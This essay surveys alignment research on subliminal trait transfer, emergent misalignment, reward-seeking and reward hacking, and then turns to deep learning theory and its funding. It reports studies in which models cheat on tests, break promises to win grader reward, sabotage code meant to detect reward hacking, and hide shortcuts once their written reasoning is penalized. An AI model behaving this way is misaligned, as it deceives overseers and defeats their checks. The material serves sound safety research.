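In emergent misalignment, a person can see that the training data contain something bad. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also pick up a trait from data that show no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that was not purely numerical and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. They first reported this result in 2025 and call it subliminal learning.

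Misalignment also passes from teacher to student through numbers. In a second experiment, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on the insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time, compared with below 1 percent for students of the control teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless. That student gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time.

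The effect appears reliably only when teacher and student share a starting model. If the numbers carried a hidden message that any model could decode, they would affect other models too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affect each other, but an OpenAI developer has said they have the same initialization. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, without training on them, never passes on the preference.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start at parameters θ₀, and the teacher takes one small gradient step Δ that lowers some loss L, such as a loss that rewards choosing owls. The student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any input x. If J lists the slopes of the outputs on x with respect to the parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. With squared error, the student's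 step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its dot product with the teacher's step is proportional to

Δ·JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. Because Δ pointed down the slope of L, moving partly in that direction also lowers L, even though x has nothing to do with owls.

A linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose the teacher starts at (0, 0) and one training step on the input (1, 2) moves it to (0.1, 0.2), raising its output on that input from 0 to 0.5. A student that also starts at (0, 0) learns to match the teacher on the input (1, 0), where the teacher outputs 0.1. The student ends at (0.1, 0), and its output on (1, 2) rises from 0 to 0.1, though it never trained on that input. A student that starts at (0.3, 0) and trains on the same data also ends at (0.1, 0), but its output on (1, 2)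 falls from 0.3 to 0.1, away from the teacher's 0.5.

The theorem guarantees a direction for one small step but no minimum size. It therefore can't explain why preferences for some animals pass from teacher to student and others do not, a pattern Cloud and colleagues also found in open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the fine-tuning method LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The theorem does not involve LoRA, but the two accounts are compatible because the choice of trainable weights could determine whether the effect is large enough to notice.

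The trait a student picks up may also differ from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers that favoured crimson or vermilion raised their students' preference for plain red even more than for the teacher's own colour. Students learned broad shifts shared by many colours first and finer distinctions later, much as deep linear networks learn strong patterns before weak ones.

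### What reward reinforces

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. When an answer y to a prompt x earns a reward r, a typical update is

θ ← θ + η(r − b)∇ln p(y | x; θ)

where b is the average reward. Answers with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely. An answer that the model never produces has no effect on training at all.

Many models now write out their reasoning z before the answer. The probability of the whole output is p(z | x) times p(y | x, z), so its logarithm is a sum and the update contains two terms:

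(r − b)[∇ln p(z | x) + ∇ln p(y | x, z)]

Even if the scoring procedure scores only the answer, the first term strengthens the reasoning that came before it, as well as computation inside the network that never appears as text. If the support model gets a high rating for a refund, the update strengthens whatever led to the refund, whether that was a check of the purchase date, a habit of agreeing, or a guess about what the rating system scores highly.

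*Puria's Shortform* (2026) describes this as competition between motivations. Each motivation leads to certain behaviour, and the one whose behaviour earns the most reward grows stronger while the others weaken. It can then spread to tasks similar to the one trained on.

### Is reward the model's goal?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained model does not automatically pursue reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, got reward for reaching coins but learned to run to the right. Turner describes reward as a signal that changes the model's parameters, and says the word "reward" wrongly suggests something the model receives and enjoys. He argues that a model will learn to seek reward only if thoughts about reward already occur during training and lead to rewarded actions.

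Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023 gave reasons to expect models to seek reward. Real scoring procedures make mistakes. A model that works out what the grader will accept can score well even where the grader is wrong, while a model that does the task as intended loses marks there. Long training on many kinds of task should therefore favour the first model, because its strategy works in all of them.

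Suppose a model reasons about its grader on 1 percent of attempts and earns an average reward of 0.9 when it does, compared with 0.8 otherwise. Suppose also that each update multiplies the probability of each approach by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds in favour of reasoning about the grader then grow by a factor of e^0.1, about 1.1, per update, and the two approaches are equally common after about 46 updates. If the model starts by reasoning about its grader on only one attempt in a million, this still takes only about 138 updates. This simplified calculation supports Cotra and Carlsmith, since even a rare strategy quickly becomes common if it earns more reward.

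But the calculation assumes that every approach contributes to every update. A model that samples 1,000 answers per update would produce a one-in-a-million approach only about once every 1,000 updates. And if reasoning about the grader earns no more reward than doing the task, it does not become more common. So Turner is right that training with reward does not necessarily produce reward-seeking. Whether it develops depends on how often the model already reasons about its grader and how often the grader is wrong.

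*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure how far a model follows what its grader rewards rather than what its developers want. Both motives produce the same behaviour when the grader and the developers agree, so the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which they disagree. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy then favours finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model is following the grader more than the leadership.

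They first checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right one on short Python tasks. Then they applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
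|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The late model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The grader's influence on coding style, tested with harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks, also tended to grow during training. The relative influence of the other authorities changed little.

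This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, though not that it always does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why the results differed. A next step would be to train copies of one open model with graders of varying reliability and see whether less reliable graders produce more reward-seeking.

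### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by making a test program report success without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied its side effects in 2025. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments known to be vulnerable to cheating, taken from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, and its scores on tests of other misbehaviour rose at about the same time. Asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. Safety training on ordinary conversations restored good behaviour there but not in tasks where the model acted as an agent.

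The study shows that reward hacking can spread to other behaviour, but it does not measure how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and taught the model how to cheat. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The grader's supposed preference shifted behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points in a version trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original.

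MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the spread by adding a line to the training prompts that described reward hacking as acceptable in these environments. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. This technique, called inoculation prompting, works like the teaching control in the insecure-code experiment. In both, the unwanted output is the same, but the changed request makes it count as following instructions.

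However, inoculation does not remove the cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which the cheating still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. Inoculation also requires developers to know which behaviour to excuse.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers might prefer to penalize cheating whenever they detect it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning at Google. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the company's full safety report. They come from a small training run that was not part of any released model:

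- Words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions that indicate cheating became 26 percent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the shortcuts became 26 percent more common, the unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention cheating less often. We would also expect this from the two-term update, because the model can avoid a penalty on z by changing the words in z without changing the answer y.

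The same problem arises when a penalty depends on an unreliable detector of bad behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports experiments in which such penalties taught models to cheat in ways the detector missed. The paper proposes leaving the detector out of the reward. Instead, when the detector flags an output, the update can change only a set of added parameters, which the developers switch off after training. In models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, this reduced or stopped the cheating and kept the improvement on the intended task. The method can work even if the detector misses some cases, provided they have enough in common with the caught cases for the added parameters to absorb both.

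### Personas learned in pretraining

One explanation for these side effects is that a pretrained model can already imitate many kinds of character, because its training text contains helpful experts, careless amateurs and villains. Fine-tuning changes which character, or persona, the model imitates. Anthropic researchers described a general version of this explanation in 2026 and called it the persona selection model.

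We can write the idea as a Bayesian update:

new odds of a malicious persona = old odds × the product, over all examples, of p(answer | malicious) / p(answer | helpful)

Suppose the malicious persona starts at odds of one to a million and is twice as likely as the helpful one to give insecure code unasked. Twenty examples then make the two about equally likely, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the user asks for insecure code, both personas are equally likely to supply it, so the odds don't change. That fits the results of the teaching control and inoculation prompting.

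Taken literally, though, the formula predicts that after 6,000 examples the model should be malicious practically all the time, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 20 percent of the questions. A persona that is malicious in code and helpful elsewhere would explain the data just as well as one that is malicious everywhere, and the stronger effect for code-like questions suggests that models learn something between the two.

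Better evidence comes from inside the models, in two 2025 studies that Betley and colleagues summarize. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues found persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. Adding or subtracting these vectors during or after training changed the amount of emergent misalignment.

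Wang and colleagues also found that at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment. In the Bayesian picture, each harmless example would then be about three times as strong as evidence against the malicious persona as an insecure example is for it.

If fine-tuning selects personas, good behaviour should spread too. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, but the effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

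### A preference for broad solutions

Emergent misalignment may also be a case of simplicity bias. "Give harmful answers" is a simpler rule than "give harmful answers about code and helpful ones about everything else", so training may reach it first. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. A summary by Intelligibberish, *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), adds that the broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and was less affected by disturbances to the model.

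In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning rate schedule. They found no strong examples of runs that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This agrees with the simplicity account, although searching over schedules on one dataset may have missed narrow solutions that another method would find.

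The explanations based on simplicity and on personas partly overlap. "Harmful" is a simple rule only for a model that already represents harmfulness as one thing across many subjects, and it would have learned that representation in pretraining. In a network with random weights, harmful medical advice and insecure code have nothing obvious in common.

### How much depends on the test?

Some researchers think the effect is shallower than either account implies. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A difference in answer length accounted for most of the near-immediate realignment that a few good examples seemed to produce. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models. They also found only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of misalignment.

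These results weaken the claim that emergent misalignment is easy to repair more than the claim that it exists, since the models still became misaligned when answer lengths were matched. But if answer length could mislead researchers about the repair, similar confounds may affect other findings.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rates also depend on the questions asked, the model that judges the answers and the score that counts as misaligned, and that most studies use the original small set of questions. A model that gives bad medical advice only because its abilities are damaged can look malicious. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. An explanation based on a single malicious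 persona would not predict this, although one based on several personas might.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The three accounts make different predictions in some cases:

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Personas from pretraining | The effect weakens if the pretraining text has few malicious characters | An equally strong effect without them |
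| Preference for broad solutions | Keeping the change narrow takes extra pressure during training | Narrow solutions that training reaches as easily as broad ones |
| Shallow effect | Rates change greatly with the questions, the judge and the length of answers | One internal change that predicts harmful behaviour under all of these |

The pretraining experiment would be expensive but could use small models, since Betley and colleagues report that other researchers have found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It has also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so it does not require later safety training.

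Internal evidence already counts somewhat against the shallow account. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models. But models with similar directions may still use different attention heads and neurons to produce the behaviour. Even shared components would be weak evidence, because circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap considerably.

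Some experiments on emergent misalignment may also involve subliminal learning. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o itself had produced when instructed to be evil, and the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to questions in a similar format. It could have learned from the meaning of numbers such as 666 and 911, or it could have picked up the trait subliminally, since teacher and student were the same model. Training an unrelated model on the same sequences would help distinguish these explanations, because that model should also become misaligned if only the meaning matters.

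### Forecasts before fine-tuning

All the explanations so far came after the surprising result. According to Intelligibberish's summary, AI safety experts in a registered survey failed to predict that fine-tuning on narrow harmful tasks would cause broader misalignment.

The field needs forecasts that researchers register before a fine-tuning run and score after it. A forecaster would receive the starting model, the training data and the training method, and would predict how often the tuned model will show each of several kinds of behaviour. Squared error is a simple way to score these predictions. If a model that never gave harmful answers gives them 20 percent of the time after tuning, a forecast of no change has a squared error of 0.04 and a forecast of 15 percent has one of 0.0025. The test should include many harmless datasets, so that a forecaster who always predicts harmful behaviour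 also scores badly.

The people who choose the test questions should also keep them secret until the forecasts are in. Otherwise forecasters will cover only the side effects they have already thought of. Nobody had thought to check, for example, whether fine-tuning a model on insecure code would lead it to give advice about hitmen. With the questions hidden, forecasters will need a method that can produce a forecast for any question.

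Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues have taken a first step toward predicting how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. They found that they could use a model's activations on a question, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. A forecaster could fit such a predictor to past fine-tuning runs and apply it to a new dataset. The predictor would have to beat a guess based on the average of those runs, and it would be most useful if it also worked for a new kind of data and a new model.

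Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how much different training pressures contribute when a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. Measuring these pressures early in a run might let researchers forecast how the trait will change over the rest of it, in time to adjust the reward.

The support company could ask for forecasts of both stages of its training. The first forecast would be how often the model will grant a refund on day 45 after fine-tuning on the 20,000 old answers. The second would be how much more often it will agree with customers who are wrong after training on predicted customer ratings, and whether its answers to questions about medicine or law will change too. The company could then train the model, test it after each stage and see how far off each forecast was.

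## Whether a theory is possible, and what work toward one looks like

Forecasting how a fine-tuned model will behave requires a theory that does not exist yet, and many researchers doubt that it ever will. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon and colleagues (April 2026, revised in November), argues that it will. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics" because it would describe how a network's parameters move during training, much as classical mechanics describes how objects move under forces.

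### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is taking shape:

- Theorists can solve some simplified models exactly, such as deep linear networks.
- Large networks become easier to describe in certain limits, such as infinite width.
- Simple formulas describe some overall results of training, such as the final loss.
- Theory can separate the effects of some settings from the rest of training, as µP does for width and learning rate.
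- Networks with different designs or data often end up alike.

In an interview with Imbue, the AI company that funds Simon's work, Daniel Kunin described an experiment on large image generators, which turn random noise into pictures. Generators trained on different datasets produced the same picture from the same noise. Regularities like this across networks are encouraging, because without them every network would need its own theory. But Josh Albrecht, Imbue's co-founder, pointed out in the same interview that the datasets must come from roughly the same source. A generator trained only on red images could not match one trained only on blue images.

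Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" here means that every assumption about the weights must eventually follow from the training procedure, and "humble" means that the theory must include a description of where it stops working. No existing result meets all seven standards. µP is useful and makes numerical predictions, but it does not predict what a network will learn. The central flow predicts the path of training, but so far only for small networks.

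In their view, learning mechanics should be the physics of deep learning. The study of features and circuits inside trained networks would be its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be its psychology. A psychologist would send the support model refund requests from many different days and record its answers. A biologist would look for the direction that encodes the purchase date and change it. A physicist would try to calculate, from the archive and the update rule, which refund rule the model will learn.

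Simon and colleagues use this comparison to answer critics who say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. They expect each level of study to support the next. But in the Imbue interview, Simon said that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics, while explaining thought from quantum physics alone is very difficult. Calculating the refund rule from the update rule may be just as difficult.

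### The missing question about objectives

None of the paper's ten open directions is about how a training objective determines behaviour. They cover solvable models, the structure of data, simplicity, the definition of a feature, infinite limits, hyperparameters, scaling exponents, curvature, optimizers and the similarity of representations. Reinforcement learning appears only as something solvable models might one day describe. The omission is surprising because Simon and colleagues also want the theory to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety.

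Progress on the ten directions would still help. If theorists knew which kind of complexity training minimizes, they could better predict which of two rules a model will learn when both fit the data. But they still would not know what a model learns from a reward, so a research programme for the whole field needs to add that question.

### Has theory helped anyone yet?

Researchers have worked on theories of neural networks for decades, but practitioners use very little of this work. In his 2024 talk *Open problems in LLM Theory, DL theory, and the theory of theory*, Telgarsky presented some of his own results as cautionary tales of "glacial progress". In 2016 he proved that some deep networks compute functions that shallow networks must be exponentially large to approximate. Eight years later, it was still unknown whether removing a single layer could make such a difference, and whether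 the result applied to functions that matter in practice. The generalization bounds that he and two colleagues published in 2017 are still loose.

*Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues posted on the Alignment Forum in spring 2026, makes a similar complaint. The reviewer thinks Simon and colleagues argue more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer says theorists have so far mostly explained results that were already known, with µP the one notable exception, and that people could have found µP by experiment or from a simple toy model.

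Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that theorists can now test their ideas quickly, and that far more people work on the problem than before. Other major sciences also took decades to develop. These points explain why the field has achieved little so far, but they are only weak evidence that it will achieve more.

The two sides also mean different things by "theory". Simon told Imbue that the large AI companies have big teams measuring how the best settings change with scale, and he counts this as an early form of theory. By that definition, practitioners use theory all the time. The reviewer means the mathematics that academics produce, and reports hearing from engineers that it has not been useful for language models. Both can be right, but if µP is the best example either side can offer, the mathematics has produced few practical results.

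### Is trial and error enough?

In a 2017 conference speech, the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. The comparison is still in use, and Simon and colleagues describe training large models as more alchemy than science. Nguyen points out that people don't call medicine alchemy, even though doctors also use treatments that nobody fully understands.

Nguyen also explains why trial and error works unusually well in AI. Training directly improves whatever number the developers choose to measure, so they can raise a score without knowing why a method works. Medical researchers can't iterate like this, for practical and ethical reasons. Adding data and computing power has also become a more predictable way to improve a model than looking for explanations of how it works. If developers only want better average performance, these are strong reasons to do without a theory.

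Testing is much less convincing for rare and serious failures. Suppose developers want to show that a model acts harmfully in fewer than one in a million uses. To be 95 percent confident, they would need about three million tests with no failures, and the tests would have to be a random sample of real use. They cannot sample situations that have not arisen yet. Nguyen argues that alignment therefore requires understanding whether a model will keep its intended goals outside its training conditions. A theory could in principle rule out a failure before anyone sees it, as engineers can for some bridge designs. No current theory comes close to doing this for a language model, so the limits of testing are a reason to want a theory rather than evidence that one is possible.

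### Could the explanation be out of reach?

Nguyen raises the possibility that a network computes its answers in a way that has no short description a person could follow. Nguyen adds that researchers often don't know at which level to look for an explanation. In a mature science, they can usually tell whether a question is about atoms or cells, but with a network they often can't tell whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, the optimizer or the data.

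Simon and colleagues answer that a theory should leave most details out, as a map does. They expect "local theories" of single parts of deep learning to be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. Some of these theories are getting closer to current systems. According to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*, the programme of a September meeting, theorists now have the first solvable models of step-by-step reasoning. The models distinguish when longer reasoning helps, stops helping or makes the answer worse.

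A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* points out that very different substances behave like a gas, but the force at which a piece of material breaks can depend on the details of that piece. Average loss seems more like gas pressure, since a formula with a few constants describes it well. Which of two refund rules a model learns may be more like a fracture, since the bracket models learned different rules in different runs. A theory that could predict only the odds of each rule could still help a company decide whether to change its data.

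### Is the explanation in the data?

The same commenter thinks theorists have been studying the wrong thing. Sophisticated theories of learning have explained very little about the best language models, which suggests that the complexity lies in the data.

The reviewer gives three replies. First, theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated mathematics that failed in practice, and the random-label experiment had already shown that a theory must account for what a network has to learn, so the failures since then add little. Second, simple toy models have been more productive than elaborate mathematics. The reviewer's example is superposition, which led to the sparse autoencoders that at least one leading AI company uses in production. Third, if theories of learning have not been useful, there is no obvious reason to expect more from a theory of data, or even to assume that an adequate explanation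 exists. The reviewer also points out that the learner must matter, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

In CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing either the labels or the type of network made a large difference to test accuracy. Simon and colleagues say the field needs theories of both.

In the Imbue interview, Simon gave more weight to the data. The code for a transformer is fairly short, and most of the gains come from the dataset. He suggested that theorists use the simplest model that still learns features and study how it responds to any data they give it. This strategy is sensible even for people who think the architecture matters, because a simple model makes the effect of the data easier to see.

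### Will AI do the work first?

One objection to human work on theory is that it may be wasted if AI systems will soon do research better than people. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that human experts working with AI will probably make the breakthroughs during a transition period, and that overseeing AI systems requires a theory people can read. The reviewer finds this their weakest reply, largely because of the disagreement over whether current theory is useful.

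AI systems have already become very good at one part of developing a theory, which is solving problems whose solutions a computer or a person can check exactly. Michael Douglas, a member of the Simons collaboration, describes how they began solving open research problems of this kind in mathematics over the past year. Researchers are also translating advanced mathematics and physics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the proof checker provides a perfect reward for further training. Deep learning theory contains many precise conjectures, for example about which boundary a certain network converges to, and AI systems may well settle a large number of them soon.

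But most of the field's big questions are not yet precise conjectures. It is clear what would count as proving a stated theorem, but a researcher who asks what a feature is, or which kind of simplicity training prefers, has to choose a definition first, and proof checkers don't test whether a definition is useful. For example, if we define a feature as any function of the input, a computer can verify many theorems about features that don't help anyone predict what a model will do.

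The difference is not absolute, because mathematicians often need new concepts to prove old conjectures, and AI systems may turn out to be good at finding concepts too. To find the right ones for deep learning, they would need to test candidates against experiments. An AI system could propose thousands of measures of simplicity and check how well each predicts the behaviour of trained networks. With so many candidates, some would fit by accident, like the prime-number count, so the final test would have to use networks left out of the search.

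People could also learn from AI systems whose reasoning they can't follow. Telgarsky compares this to chess, where players improve by watching an evaluation bar that shows a computer's estimate of which side is ahead. A system that reliably classified conjectures as true or false could guide theorists in the same way, even if nobody could understand its proofs.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

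Much of the theory comes from small university groups. The paper by Simon and colleagues began at a week-long retreat in the Berkshires, where young researchers from several institutions had met to share ideas. Telgarsky says that jobs are rare, nobody agrees on how to judge results, and many theorists leave for applied research or industry. The company teams that study scaling have more computing power, and Simon describes a natural division of labour with them in which, for example, an engineer measures an exponent of about two and a theorist works out why.

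The Simons Foundation supports the largest of the university collaborations described here, directed by Surya Ganguli of Stanford. The collaboration began in 2025 with 22 principal investigators, according to OneNeuro (2025), a neuroscience initiative at Johns Hopkins University. The foundation may extend the initial four-year grant by three years.

Timaeus, a research organization founded in October 2023, applies singular learning theory to AI safety and studies how structure develops in networks during training. *Timaeus in 2024* describes the organization's growth from four people to eight and lists the validation of singular learning theory within deep learning among its successes. That claim is too strong if it means that SGD follows the Bayesian formula, because the transformer experiments matched the formula only qualitatively.

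The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research in many fields, including learning theory. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first round. One funded project, by Eva Silverstein and Ganguli, will test Energy Conserving Descent, an optimizer designed so that the solutions it reaches follow a known probability distribution. If this holds for large networks, researchers could calculate the odds of each solution without assuming that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner. The project will also examine whether researchers can steer training towards a complex but correct solution, such as the thirty-day refund rule, when a simpler, wrong one is available.

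By far the largest sum has gone to Resolution, a nonprofit that began in June 2026 as Sequent. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the head of Coefficient Giving, Resolution's funder, calling the $160 million grant the funder's biggest for technical AI safety so far. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of it depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution is also betting on automated research. Its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, argues that theory makes automation more effective by helping researchers decide which directions are worth pursuing.

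| Recipient | Funding | Work it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Simons collaboration | Up to $2 million a year for four years | Physics and mathematics of learning |
| Timaeus | About $2.5 million for 2025 | Singular learning theory and AI safety |
| Alignment Project | £27 million for 60 projects | Alignment research in many fields |
| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Theory, experiments and automation for alignment |

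Resolution's grant is 20 times the maximum the Simons collaboration can receive in its first four years. Resolution works on alignment as a whole, so the two are not directly comparable, but funders are willing to pay much more for theory with a safety goal.

New applicants have fewer options now. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists a call from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, with $300,000 to $1 million for research on detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models, but that call closed in May. Resolution plans to give a small part of its grant to outside researchers.

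### What the experiments need

Researchers need published training data and saved versions of models from different stages of training. Without the data, they can't tell whether a model has solved a mathematics problem or remembered a similar one. The Simons collaboration therefore uses fully open mathematics models to compare a model's success on a problem with how far the problem is from the training set. Because Olmo 3's developers published saved versions, an outside researcher was able to repeat the reward-seeking test first used on o3, and got a negative result.

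Training small models on artificial data lets researchers control what the models could have learned beforehand. This matters for a long-running dispute about whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities or only makes existing ones more likely to appear. With an ordinary language model, it is hard to rule out that the model had already learned the ability from its pretraining text. Andrew Saxe, another member of the Simons collaboration, used an artificial task in which models apply rules to simplify strings of symbols, and the researchers know exactly what pretraining contained. After reinforcement learning, transformers solved problems that had been nearly impossible for them.

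Training first made the basic steps more reliable, and then the models began to combine several steps into one. With the rules ab → c and cd → e, for example, a combined step would turn abd directly into e. Combining steps can greatly increase the success rate. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, a 40-step solution succeeds 13 percent of the time and a 10-step solution 60 percent. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce new procedures, at least in this small setting, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large language models.

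Repeated training runs require computing power that many university groups lack, which is why the Alignment Project offers cloud computing along with money. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier to demonstrate underspecification. Detecting small effects takes even more runs. For example, if a change in the data raised the share of models that learn the right rule from 30 to 50 percent, ten runs with the change and ten without would give a standard error of 21 points, larger than the 20-point difference itself. With a hundred runs of each, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the effect would be fairly clear. Nguyen warns that repeating the same experiment is not enough, because conclusions about which method is best often change when researchers vary the settings.

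Registering predictions in advance takes very little effort by comparison. Without the registered survey of AI safety experts, critics could have dismissed emergent misalignment as obvious in hindsight.
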